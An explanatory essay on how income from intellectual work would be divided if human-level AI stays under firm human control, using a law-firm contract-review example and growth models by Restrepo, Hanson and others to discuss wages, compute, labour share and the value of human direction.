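# Who gains from intellectual work if human-level AI stays under human control

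## Define the scenario and list who can be paid

Lawyers, engineers, scientists and many others make a living from intellectual work. If AI becomes able to do all of that work, and people still decide what the AI does, the income these professions now earn must go to someone else. Economists already study who that might be. At a conference in September 2025, described in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked fellow economists to assume such AI and work out what it means for their own fields. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) names nine "grand challenges" and lists income distribution and decision-making power separately. These are different issues, since a society could keep every decision about AI in human hands while most of its members earn little from AI.

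### What the scenario assumes

Human-level AI means AI that can do any intellectual task a skilled person can, given enough computing power. This definition covers only ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more common term, in terms of the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The definition in OpenAI's charter also requires independence, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

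Whether AI has already reached general intelligence depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that it had against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. The result under the economic definitions was inconclusive because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. For a question about income, the relevant test is whether AI can do the work that people now earn money from. The words "given enough computing" leave the cost open, because an AI may be able to do a task but be more expensive than a person. Compute means the computing capacity that AI runs on, including its chips and energy.

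Firm human control means that people or their organisations set the AI's goals and can stop or redirect it, and that the AI owns nothing. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) describe OpenAI's plan, which is for much the same scenario. They want powerful systems to stay under human control, reject automating everything, and expect that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". This leaves open whether many people could make a living from that role.

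The scenario excludes AI that escapes human control, since nobody could then count on any division of the income. Owning capital might not prevent such an escape. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. Capital had meant farmland until industry changed what counted as capital, and the old owners' control then weakened. The scenario also excludes AI that holds property in its own name. In a chapter that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Hadfield and Koh imagine an economy full of AI agents acting as economic actors in their own right. An agent that pays a supplier from a company's account still fits the scenario, because the money belongs to the company.

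### Control without a human act in each task

People can control an AI without taking part in each of its tasks. An AI is autonomous if it can complete a task without human action between start and finish, and an autonomous AI can be under complete human control. The most common mistake at this stage is to infer that people will stay employed because they stay in charge.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from a system's capability. It grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In one example, the model, the tools and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same, and only the role changes. An operator plans the work and calls on the AI for search queries or summaries. A consultant comments on the AI's plan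 and asks for changes. The AI contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs confirmation of an important step. An observer can read a log and press an emergency off-switch while the AI writes the whole report.

All five arrangements are compatible with firm human control. Even the observer can stop the AI and restart it with new instructions. But the human share of the work ranges from most of the job to almost none.

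An organisation can also give AI less autonomy than it is able to handle. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades an agent's ability on one scale and the autonomy its organisation allows on another. Ability informs how much autonomy the agent gets but does not determine it. A rule can therefore keep a person in a task that AI could finish alone, and the job then depends on that rule staying in place.

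*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that higher autonomy always means less frequent or weaker outside direction and oversight. How much work humans must do to keep control depends on the form of control. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call human approval of every action an extreme form.

Suppose a law firm has AI review 1,000 contracts. If a lawyer spends five minutes approving each review, the work takes 83 hours. If the lawyer instead spends an hour on the instructions and five minutes on each of 20 contracts picked at random, it takes under three hours. With 10,000 contracts, approving every review takes 833 hours of paid human time, about 300 times as much as the instructions and sample, which still take under three hours. The firm is in control either way, though a sample of 20 may be too small where one missed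 clause could cost millions.

### Where the AI's wage goes

An AI that owns nothing cannot keep a wage, so whatever a buyer pays for its work ends up with people or their organisations. Any money the buyer saves by using the AI stays with the buyer. This follows from accounting alone, so it holds however good the AI becomes.

Contract review shows who can be paid for intellectual work. When one company buys another, lawyers read the target's contracts to find, for instance, clauses that let a customer leave if the business changes hands. Suppose a law firm bills $100,000 to review 1,000 contracts. Junior lawyers earn $60,000 for reading them. This is execution, which means carrying out intellectual work once it is clear what is wanted. A partner earns $20,000 for direction, which means choosing what to do (here, which clauses to look for), judging which result is better, checking it and answering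 for it. The office costs $10,000, and the remaining $10,000 is profit.

AI now does the reading for $1,000, which covers the model and the compute. The job costs $59,000 less than before, and any of six groups could end up with the difference.

| Possible recipient | What they bring | How the $59,000 could reach them |
|---|---|---|
| People who direct the AI | Direction | Few partners are good enough, so the bill stays at $100,000 and the partner earns $79,000 |
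| Other workers | Tasks that AI does not do, such as inspecting the target's factory | Cheap reviews lead to more takeovers, inspectors run short and their fees rise |
| Owners of compute | Chips, data centres and energy | Compute runs short, and its price climbs until the reading costs almost $60,000 again |
| Model developers | The trained model | Only one developer's model is good enough, and the developer charges almost $60,000 for it |
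| Owners of opportunities | Access to the problem; here, the company for sale | Rival bidders all save on lawyers, and each can offer $59,000 more for the company |
| Buyers | The demand for the review | Many law firms have the same AI and compete, and the bill falls to $41,000 |

An opportunity is a problem defined well enough, and open enough in law and practice, for someone to earn money by solving it. The seller in the example owns one because nobody can review the contracts without the seller's permission.

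Economists disagree about who is likeliest to gain. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) favours model developers. It argues that competition lowers the return on hardware, because anyone can rent broadly similar chips, while a trained model and its brand command a markup. The paper assumes this about a future steady state and does not estimate it from today's data. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points instead to the physical resources that run the models, and to insurance and verification (establishing that a piece of AI work does what was wanted). Much of this disagreement is about which of these things a competitor could copy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that the technology's effects depend on who owns the AI, who holds rights over data and who has bargaining power.

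The cost of execution has already fallen sharply in legal work. Law360 reported an early comparison in which junior lawyers took 56 minutes and cost about $74 per document, while most AI models took one to five minutes and cost 25 cents or less. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which presents an AI system for legal work, gives a cost of $0.81 per matter, against an estimated $4,399 for lawyers. This gap overstates the saving because the lawyers' figure uses assumed hours and a $349 billing rate, which covers more than their pay, and neither figure includes the cost of reviewing the result.

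The money goes to reviewing, because AI can read a contract for almost nothing but somebody has to find its errors. In the tests reported in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), the cheapest system made 17 judgments on each contract for about two hundredths of a cent. It got 77% of them right, or roughly four errors per contract. A model that cost six times as much still made about three.

Law firms and their clients are arguing over who keeps the savings from AI. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup want proof that AI is lowering their legal bills, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026), and Morgan Stanley is moving much of its outside legal work towards competitive bidding. The chief in-house lawyer of Compass Group complained at a London event that the company's legal spending on acquisitions had not fallen far enough, despite its law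 firms' heavy investment in AI (Legal Futures, *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs*, 2026). Harris-Davison (2026) reports in *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI DIY advice* that companies increasingly do legal work themselves with in-house teams and AI. These accounts come largely from clients, who have an interest in complaining, and they do not measure how the savings are split. They suggest that law firms have kept a good part of the savings so far, and that clients are relying on competition to recover it.

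### The economic terms

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged. If a partner can check 100 reviews a day and ten juniors already produce 100, an eleventh junior adds nothing, no matter how able. In a competitive market, an employer pays a worker no more than the value of the worker's marginal product. Once AI can read a contract for $1, a junior who reads it instead saves the firm only $1, so the firm will pay the junior at most $1 for that work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds a model of the whole economy around this cap on pay.

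Two inputs are substitutes if a fall in the price of one lowers the demand for the other, and complements if it raises that demand. AI is a substitute for the junior lawyers. It is a complement to the partner, at least at first, because cheap drafts are of little use until someone checks them. If AI also learns to check drafts, it becomes a substitute for the partner too.

In economics, rent is the amount the owner of something scarce is paid beyond what is needed to keep it in use. A partner who earns $79,000 but would do the job for $20,000 receives $59,000 in rent. Owners of chips, models or licences can also earn rent for as long as others cannot supply the same thing.

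Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the price. A client who would have paid up to $150,000 for the review has a surplus of $50,000 at the old price and $109,000 once the price falls to $41,000. A smaller company that values the review at $50,000 used to go without, but now buys one and gains $9,000. Neither gain appears in anyone's wages or profits, so counting only incomes would leave both out.

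The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for working. It can also be calculated for a single bill, ignoring the wages included in the office costs and the AI fee. Originally, $80,000 of the $100,000 bill was pay, or 80%. If competition cuts the bill to $41,000, pay is $20,000, just under half. But the labour share can also stay nearly the same while pay shifts greatly among workers. If the partner captures the saving, pay is $79,000, or 79% of the bill, although the juniors have lost everything they earned from the job.

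### Essential and still cheap

Water is cheap and diamonds are expensive, even though people need water to live and can easily live without diamonds. Adam Smith described this puzzle in 1776, and later economists solved it by looking at marginal value, which is the value of one more unit rather than of the whole supply. Where water is plentiful, one more litre is worth very little.

Even where human direction is essential, the rent it earns could be small or large, depending on how many people can provide it. Suppose the law makes every AI contract review worthless until a qualified lawyer signs it, and clients need 100 signatures a month. If 500 lawyers would each sign ten a month at $300 apiece, they could supply 5,000, and competition would keep the fee near $300 even when the review is worth $100,000 to the client. If only five lawyers qualify, they can sign only 50, so the fee rises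 until half the clients give up. It could reach tens of thousands of dollars, nearly all of it rent.

So even if AI will always need people, we can infer little from that about what those people will earn. At the London event, the Compass lawyer called judgement "the differentiator" between law firms, but it benefits lawyers only while few of them have it. The panel also worried about how juniors would acquire judgement once the routine work had gone. If juniors don't acquire it, experienced lawyers could become scarcer and better paid for some years, until AI or a new form of training fills the gap.

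### The steps that follow

Finding out who gains takes eight further steps.

| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| Price the work that AI can do | What can a person still earn for a task that AI can also do? |
| Separate direction from execution | Which parts of a job remain when AI does the execution? |
| Find out which input is scarce | Is the shortage in human time, compute, opportunities or something else? |
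| Estimate the cost of checking AI work | How much human time does verification take, and does it grow with the volume of work? |
| Test whether direction can be handed to AI | Can AI also choose, judge and check while people keep control? |
| Follow the payment from buyer to chip-maker | How much of the buyer's money does each company along the way keep? |
| Compare the forecast with wages and employment | Have pay and jobs up to December 2026 moved as the models predict? |
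| Trace the income to households and compare remedies | Which households own what earns the income, and what could policy change? |

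## Price the work that AI can do

The cap that AI puts on pay is harder to work out for a whole economy than for a single law firm, because workers move to other tasks, the price of compute changes as people find more uses for it, and a wage buys more when goods get cheaper. Two growth models include effects of this kind. In one, wages eventually collapse, while in the other, total wages never fall below their old level.

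### Machines that help workers and then replace them

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by Hanson, presents the earlier model, which adds intelligent machines to standard growth theory. In the model, the economy has many kinds of job, and either a person or a computer can fill each one. Doing one job better makes the others more valuable. A computer that takes over one person's job therefore raises the value of the work done by the people alongside it.

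People have a bigger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others. As computers get cheaper, they take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest, then jobs where it is larger. While people still do most jobs, workers gain more from working alongside computers than they lose from being replaced by them, and wages rise with the economy. Once computers do most jobs, the loss from replacement is larger. Investors build machine workers until one more would only just pay for itself, and people who compete with those machines can earn no more than the machines bring in for their owners. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, so in the model wages eventually halve every two years too.

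The economy meanwhile grows 45% a year instead of 4.3%, partly because employers can add machine workers as fast as they want. People who own capital get richer. Wages can also keep up with growth if people want certain services only from other people. Other economists have since developed this exception much further.

The collapse in wages depends on how much output grows when inputs increase. With Hanson's figures, doubling every input, including people and machines, raises output by only about 70%. The economy behaves as if it relied on something in fixed supply, such as land, so each worker has less of it as machine workers multiply.

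### How labour and compute come to add up

Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, left this shortage out of his model, in which doubling the inputs doubles output. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work for some finite amount of compute, and that the economy's stock of compute keeps growing without limit. This includes physical work, on the assumption that AI can run the necessary machines. The AI in his model can therefore do more than human-level AI, which covers only intellectual tasks.

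People and compute are interchangeable within a task, at a fixed rate that differs between tasks. If replacing one worker takes 4 units of compute, then 100 workers and 400 units together do as much as 200 workers.

Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can keep growing only if the economy does ever more of that work or values it ever more highly. He suggests this might include energy production, science, logistics and decision-making. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price rising without limit. His examples are hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges, though he calls all these examples illustrative.

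Compute is eventually used in all bottleneck work. Suppose only people kept doing one of these tasks. As compute grew, everything else would become plentiful, and an extra hour of that task would become more valuable. Eventually that hour would be worth more than the compute needed to do the same work, and someone would automate the task.

From then on, compute and labour add up. Because compute is now at work in every bottleneck task, a person who does some of the work frees compute for use elsewhere. Someone who saves 4 units is worth exactly as much as 4 more units of compute. Leaving supplementary work aside, this gives

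output = A × (compute + compute that workers save),

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. People do best in whichever of their tasks saves the most compute. In a competitive market their wage is A times the number of units they save.

People in supplementary work also cannot earn more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because employers would switch to AI. Such work stays entirely human only while it pays less than that.

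The wage settles at a constant value, and the number of workers does not grow with compute. Total pay therefore has a ceiling while output keeps rising, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

In a simple example, an economy has two tasks and 100 workers, who can do either task. Output is the square root of the product of the amounts of work done on the two tasks. Before AI, 50 workers do each task, output is √(50 × 50) = 50, and each worker earns 0.5. Once AI arrives, replacing a worker takes 4 units of compute in task 1 and 1 unit in task 2.

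Employers first use compute in task 2, where each unit replaces more labour, and workers move to task 1. With 400 units of compute, all 100 workers do task 1, compute does as much of task 2 as 400 workers could, and output is √(100 × 400) = 200. Employers split any further compute between the two tasks. One more unit then adds 0.25 to output, so a worker whose work would otherwise take 4 units of compute earns 4 × 0.25 = 1.

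| Units of compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 225 | 150 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1% |

Workers end up with twice their old wage but 1% of the economy's income. Wages can therefore rise while labour's share of income falls.

Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. At that rate, the example economy would go from 400 units to 39,600 in just under five years, so the drop from 50% to 1% could be quick.

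The real economy may still be near the top of the table. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for the world's computing capacity and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. By that measure, the world's computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains, while the workforce has more than 3 billion people. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, it would take roughly 11 to 16 years to match the workforce. But AI may need much less compute than a brain to do the same job. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models, though such agents are less capable than skilled people.

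Wages can also keep rising if AI does research. In an extension of the model, Restrepo lets compute improve technology, which makes both people and compute more productive. If ideas get harder to find at a rate where doubling compute improves technology by 41%, his equations imply that wages also rise by 41% and output by 183%. Labour's share of income still tends to zero.

### Smooth and sudden transitions

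The table follows what Restrepo calls a compute-binding transition. Developers already know how to automate both tasks, and only a shortage of compute keeps employers from doing so. Employers first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and total pay rises as they automate more. Pay in a particular occupation can dip for a while as workers leave a newly automated task, but it does not jump.

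In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful but AI can't yet do some tasks. Suppose the example economy has 39,600 units of compute, but AI can do only task 2. All 100 workers therefore do task 1, which is scarce compared with task 2. Output is about 1,990 and the wage is 9.95, about 20 times its level before AI. If a developer then finds a way to automate task 1, output rises to 10,000 and the wage falls to 1.

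The workers are as good at task 1 as before, but they have lost the premium they earned when only they could do it. High and rising pay for a task that AI cannot yet do is weak evidence that the pay will last, because the scarcity that raises pay also gives developers a reason to automate the task.

Physical work could be in this position for some time. If AI masters intellectual work while robots lag behind, the work of electricians and nurses would be like task 1, and their pay could rise sharply. Lawyers and engineers would gain only if they could retrain for these jobs, and the added competition would hold down the pay of the electricians and nurses already working.

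### Why a 13-fold price fall is not a 13-fold pay cut

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of a PhD-level science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

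If AI gets 13 times cheaper, the people who compete with it don't necessarily become 13 times poorer, though people often read such figures as a wage forecast. In the two-task economy, if the compute that AI needs halves in both tasks, from 4 and 1 units to 2 and 0.5, a worker in task 1 saves only 2 units. But each unit of compute does twice as much work, so its value doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, and the wage stays at 1. With 39,600 units of compute, output nearly doubles to 19,900, and the labour share halves to 0.5%.

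Something similar has happened with chip prices. In a conversation with two economists in June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out. Smarter models had made an hour on the same chip more valuable.

Wages change when AI needs less compute for one task but not for others. Halving the compute for task 1 alone, where the people work, cuts the wage by 29%. Halving it for task 2 alone raises the wage by 41%, because workers pay less for what AI makes while their own work is as hard to replace as before.

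When AI makes a kind of work cheaper, real pay for that work falls more if the work accounts for a smaller share of spending. Suppose AI can already do everything, workers cannot change tasks, and AI then becomes 13 times cheaper at one task only. In a model of this kind, real pay for that task falls 3.6-fold if the task accounts for half of all spending, and almost 13-fold if it accounts for 1%. A contract reader with no other skill can therefore lose nearly that much, even though the average worker does not.

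Dollar salaries are a poor guide to who gains. A salary that falls from $52,000 to $4,000 buys as much as before if every price also falls 13-fold. But if rent stays at $15,000 a year, the new salary covers little more than three months of it. AI cannot easily make housing in a popular city cheaper, so a fall in dollar wages that left others unharmed would hurt a household that spends most of its income on housing there.

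The 13-fold figure is also only a rough measure of what it costs to replace a worker, and Roodman and Bye warn against reading it as exact. In their data, the cost falls 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given level of performance, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the usual fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes it to market forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms. It cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr wrote that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices.

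A benchmark can only show the price of work that AI already does. But a worker's pay can't exceed the cost of automating the most compute-intensive task they can do, and that task may not have an AI price yet.

### What comparative advantage protects

A common argument for optimism goes back to David Ricardo's theory of trade between countries. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its advantage will be larger in some tasks than in others. People can specialise where their disadvantage is smallest and trade with the AI's owners, which benefits both.

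This is correct in the two-task economy. People specialise in task 1, which takes AI four times as much compute as task 2, and they earn 1 instead of 0.5. If AI needed the same compute for both tasks, people would gain nothing from specialising, and the wage would stay at 0.5. The wage depends on the ratio between the two compute requirements, so halving both did not change it.

But under this argument, wages are protected and the labour share is not. In the simplest textbook case both countries specialise, which would leave task 1 entirely to people. Restrepo points out that this cannot continue as the AI sector keeps growing, because the economy would have more and more of task 2 and a fixed amount of task 1. Compute has to be used for both tasks, and its cost then sets the price of human work. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell, head of economics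 at Epoch AI, makes a comparison with Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, even though the rest of the world earns far more in total.

Even the gain in wages assumes that hiring a person costs nothing beyond the wage. Patel doubts this, because companies may come to organise production around AI workers that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form people cannot read. Trammell agreed, and added that one slow or unreliable human step could lower the quality of the whole product. Suppose fitting a person into such a company uses up 3 of the 4 units of compute that the person saves. The wage then falls from 1 to 0.25. If it uses up all 4, nobody will hire the person at any wage.

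Someone who could earn only 0.25 would do better to leave and work with other people without AI, because everyone in that group would still earn 0.5.

### Whether total wages can fall

Restrepo's proof relies on the option of working without AI. In it, 1% of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, move to a zone without AI and work as people did before. Since doubling the inputs doubles output at any scale, they produce 1% of what the economy produced before AI. The rest of the economy loses what they were adding to its output, which in a competitive market equals their wages. Competitive markets already maximize total output, so the zone can't produce more than the rest of the economy loses. These workers must therefore already earn at least 1% of what the economy produced before AI, which means the whole workforce earns at least all of it.

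The proof covers only total pay. Suppose 50 of the 100 workers can do only task 1 and the other 50 can do only task 2. Before AI, each of them earns 0.5. Afterwards, a task 1 worker saves 4 units of compute and earns 1, while a task 2 worker saves 1 unit and earns 0.25. Total pay rises from 50 to 62.5, but the task 2 workers lose half their pay.

The proof also holds only if the zone has everything its members used before. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if output depends on another finite resource, such as land or energy, because the zone would then have to compete with the AI economy for it.

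Adding land to the example economy shows how much workers could lose. Output is now work to the power 0.8 times land to the power 0.2. At first, 100 workers on 100 plots produce 100 units, of which the workers earn 80 and the landowners 20. AI then adds the work of 9,900 more people on the same land. Output rises to about 3,980, but the wage falls by 60%, from 0.80 to 0.32. Workers who wanted to leave and farm without AI would have to pay 40 times as much rent per plot as before. Wages in Hanson's model fall for much the same reason.

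Restrepo gives two reasons why such losses may be limited. AI could increase the supply of land and energy, for instance by finding better ways to produce power. Even if it did not, wages and land rents together would still rise, from 100 to about 830 in the example. But workers who own no land would still lose in that example, because total wages fall from 80 to about 32 while land rents rise from 20 to almost 800.

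How safe total wages are therefore depends on how quickly AI relieves the shortages it makes worse. The proof does not settle this, because it compares the AI economy with one that uses only labour.

### Work that people buy because a person does it

The analysis so far assumes that buyers don't care who does the work, but some do. For a listener who wants to hear a human pianist, a robot's performance is a different product, even if it is perfect, and no amount of compute can change that.

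In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, builds a theory of future jobs on this. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them, including teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and the arts. When AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people become richer in real terms. If richer people want relational services more than additional ordinary goods, spending and jobs move to the relational sector.

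Economic history gives this some support. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, although Americans eat no less. Part of such a shift is a price effect, because food gets cheaper and takes less of people's money. The rest is an income effect, since people want different things as they get richer. Imas cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75% of these shifts between sectors to income effects. Similarly, the richest fifth of American households today spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

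These figures show that richer people buy more services, but not that they want a human to provide them, because until recently only humans could. Experiments with art prints come closer to testing this. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for prints and varied how many copies existed and whether AI had helped make them. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print, but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas infers that buyers see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce. In the conversation with Patel he described a starker result, in which the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI prints. Either way, the experiments concern the value of owning something rare, so they are only weak evidence about what nurses will be paid.

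Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, among other things, with keeping customers in the cafés. Imas takes this as an early sign, since a machine can easily make coffee. The evidence, however, is one company's account of its own change of strategy.

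Restrepo answered the general argument before Imas made it. He assumes that AI can make up for the lack of a human touch with enough compute. He asks readers to imagine an AI that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and he doubts that they would still insist on a human. If he is right, pay for relational work is capped in the same way as pay for other work, but at a higher level. He still expects people to do much of this work, because automating it would cost more than it is worth. But if some buyers would refuse the AI at any price, his assumption fails for those services, and compute doesn't limit what those buyers pay.

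In his Forethought essay, Trammell first shows how strong the case for human work could be. Suppose people's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction as human-made goods, but people eventually have enough of them. With one unit of each, 9% of spending goes to human work. If machine-made goods grow to 5 units, the share rises to 52%, and at 10 units to 99%. Human work can therefore take most of people's spending even if they don't care much about it, as long as they tire of everything else.

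Trammell nonetheless expects the labour share to approach zero, mainly because inventors keep adding new things to want, so people will not tire of goods made without human labour. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could use and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Yet the share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero today, because people found cars and smartphones to buy instead. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because many new drinks were close substitutes, even though none was exactly like it.

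He adds that human services take up the customer's time. To attract customers, a ride with a human driver has to be better than the same ride in a driverless car, and an evening at the theatre has to be better than any entertainment AI can devise. As the alternatives improve, some people would turn down the human version even if it were free. Other scarce things, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, will also compete for rich people's money.

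Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Craftsmen lost out to factories when most households had to buy whatever was cheapest, and richer households may choose differently. He accepts that the labour share may well fall, but expects it to stay well above zero.

In a comment on the essay, Trammell objected to using today's rich as a guide to a richer future, because today's rich choose among the goods that exist now and growth also brings new ones. A medieval lord with 40 times the average income spent much of it on servants, but an American on $40,000 a year, who can buy far more, does not. This is a serious problem for the evidence from household spending, and the history of income effects does not remove it, since new products were part of that history too. But the 50 million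 jobs are a problem for the comparison with singers. Nobody knows how many of those workers have their jobs because customers want a person and how many because no machine can yet do the work. Imas wants researchers to find out by asking customers what they would pay for a service with a human and for the same service without one.

Clients would probably not pay much more to have a person do most of the work that lawyers, engineers and scientists do. A company that buys another wants to know which contracts are risky, and it gains nothing from having a person read them. Patients may feel differently about hearing a diagnosis. Imas counts a doctor's job as relational if patients will pay more to hear the news from a person, even when AI has done everything else. He does not extend this to people who manage AI, and he expects monitoring AI systems and writing their prompts to be "transitional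 roles".

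## Separate direction from execution

AI caps pay for individual tasks, but most jobs combine many tasks. A partner who supervises a contract review does little of the reading, so an AI that reads contracts for $1 each takes over little of the partner's work. The partner's pay then depends on what the rest of the job involves and how many other people could do it.

### The parts of direction

Suppose the partner's $20,000 pays for 40 hours of work.

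| Part of direction | In the contract review | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finding what is worth doing | Noticing that the main danger is in the supplier contracts, which nobody had planned to read | 4 |
| Knowing which action suits which situation | Deciding whether a risky clause calls for a lower price, a waiver from the customer or no deal | 8 |
| Specifying | Writing down which clauses count as risky | 6 |
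| Checking | Comparing the findings with the contracts | 20 |
| Answering for the result | Signing the report and bearing the blame if it is wrong | 2 |

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, calls this arrangement a "sandwich" in which people state what they want, machines do the work, and people check it and take responsibility. But the human parts involve very different kinds of work. Checking takes half of the partner's hours, so if AI took over only that, the firm would need half as much of the partner's time for each review. Taking responsibility for the result requires two hours, but the client may value it more than all the rest.

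Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, calls general claims about judgement "too coarse", including the common view that these parts are a single skill that gains value whenever AI gets cheaper. Hill separates prediction from three other activities. Evaluation measures something against a criterion, organisational judgement settles which considerations matter and what to conclude from them, and authorisation commits the organisation's money or name. The cost of one can fall sharply while the others stay expensive. Jev, the AI model in the title, is a commercial product for fast, cheap scoring and checking. With such a tool, a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might check all of them, but someone would still have to choose the criteria.

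### From cheap prediction to valuable judgement

The idea that AI makes judgement more valuable owes much to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto. In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), they described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from known information, so a diagnosis counts as a prediction.

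They divide any activity into data, prediction, judgement, action and outcome. When a patient comes to a doctor in pain, the X-rays and blood tests are data. The doctor predicts what each treatment would do, then judges which is best given the patient's age, family and attitude to side effects. Treatment is the action, and recovery is the outcome. Cheap machine prediction replaces the doctor's skill at predicting, but it also leads to more diagnoses. Doctors and patients then have more treatment decisions to make, which raises the demand for judgement.

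The argument holds only if judgement is different from prediction. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines judgement as working out what each action would be worth in each situation. Its example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that may be fraudulent.

Suppose AI predicts a 20% chance that a $100 payment is fraudulent. The bank earns $2 if it approves a genuine payment and loses $100 if it approves a fraudulent one, so approving loses $18.40 on average. If refusing a genuine customer costs the bank $10 in goodwill, refusing loses only $8 on average, so the bank should refuse. But if an insulted customer is likely to switch banks, and the cost is really $50, refusing loses $40 on average and the bank should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the right decision depends on someone's estimate of what it costs to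 insult a genuine customer.

The gain may not go to the expert whose predictions AI replaces. Radiologists mainly tell other doctors what a scan probably shows. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether the radiologist is the best person to decide if a patient needs a biopsy, or whether someone later in the patient's care should decide. If someone else should, AI predictions make that person's judgement more valuable, rather than the radiologist's.

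### The chance of finding the next improvement

By 2025 the three economists had split judgement in two. The title of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) comes from Steve Jobs, who compared computers to bicycles because they let people go further with less effort. The model describes a person who improves a piece of work in rounds, such as an engineer refining a design. Three abilities matter:

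- Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be improved.
- Implementation skill is the ability to carry the improvement out.
- Payoff judgement is the ability to get value from the result, by knowing what to do with it.

Implementation skill belongs to execution, and the other two belong to direction. The model has no separate place for specifying, checking or answering for the result.

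In the simplest version, the engineer finds an improvement in each round with probability g. An improvement adds M, which is its value minus the cost of the engineer's effort. The engineer then looks for another, and the work ends the first time the search fails. Let V be the expected value of the whole process. With probability g, the engineer gains M and is back at the start, with V still to come. Otherwise the engineer gets nothing more. So

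V = g(M + V).

Subtracting gV from both sides gives V(1 − g) = gM, and therefore

V = gM / (1 − g).

An engineer with g = 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and an engineer with g = 0.9 makes nine. Suppose AI doubles M from 10 to 20 for both.

| | V before AI | V with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| g = 0.9 | 90 | 180 | 90 |
| Gap | 80 | 160 | |

The gap in value between the two engineers doubles, though the better one is still worth nine times as much as the other. The gap grows because the better engineer finds more improvements and AI has made each one worth more, without making anyone better at finding them. In the model, people with better opportunity judgement always gain more from a better tool.

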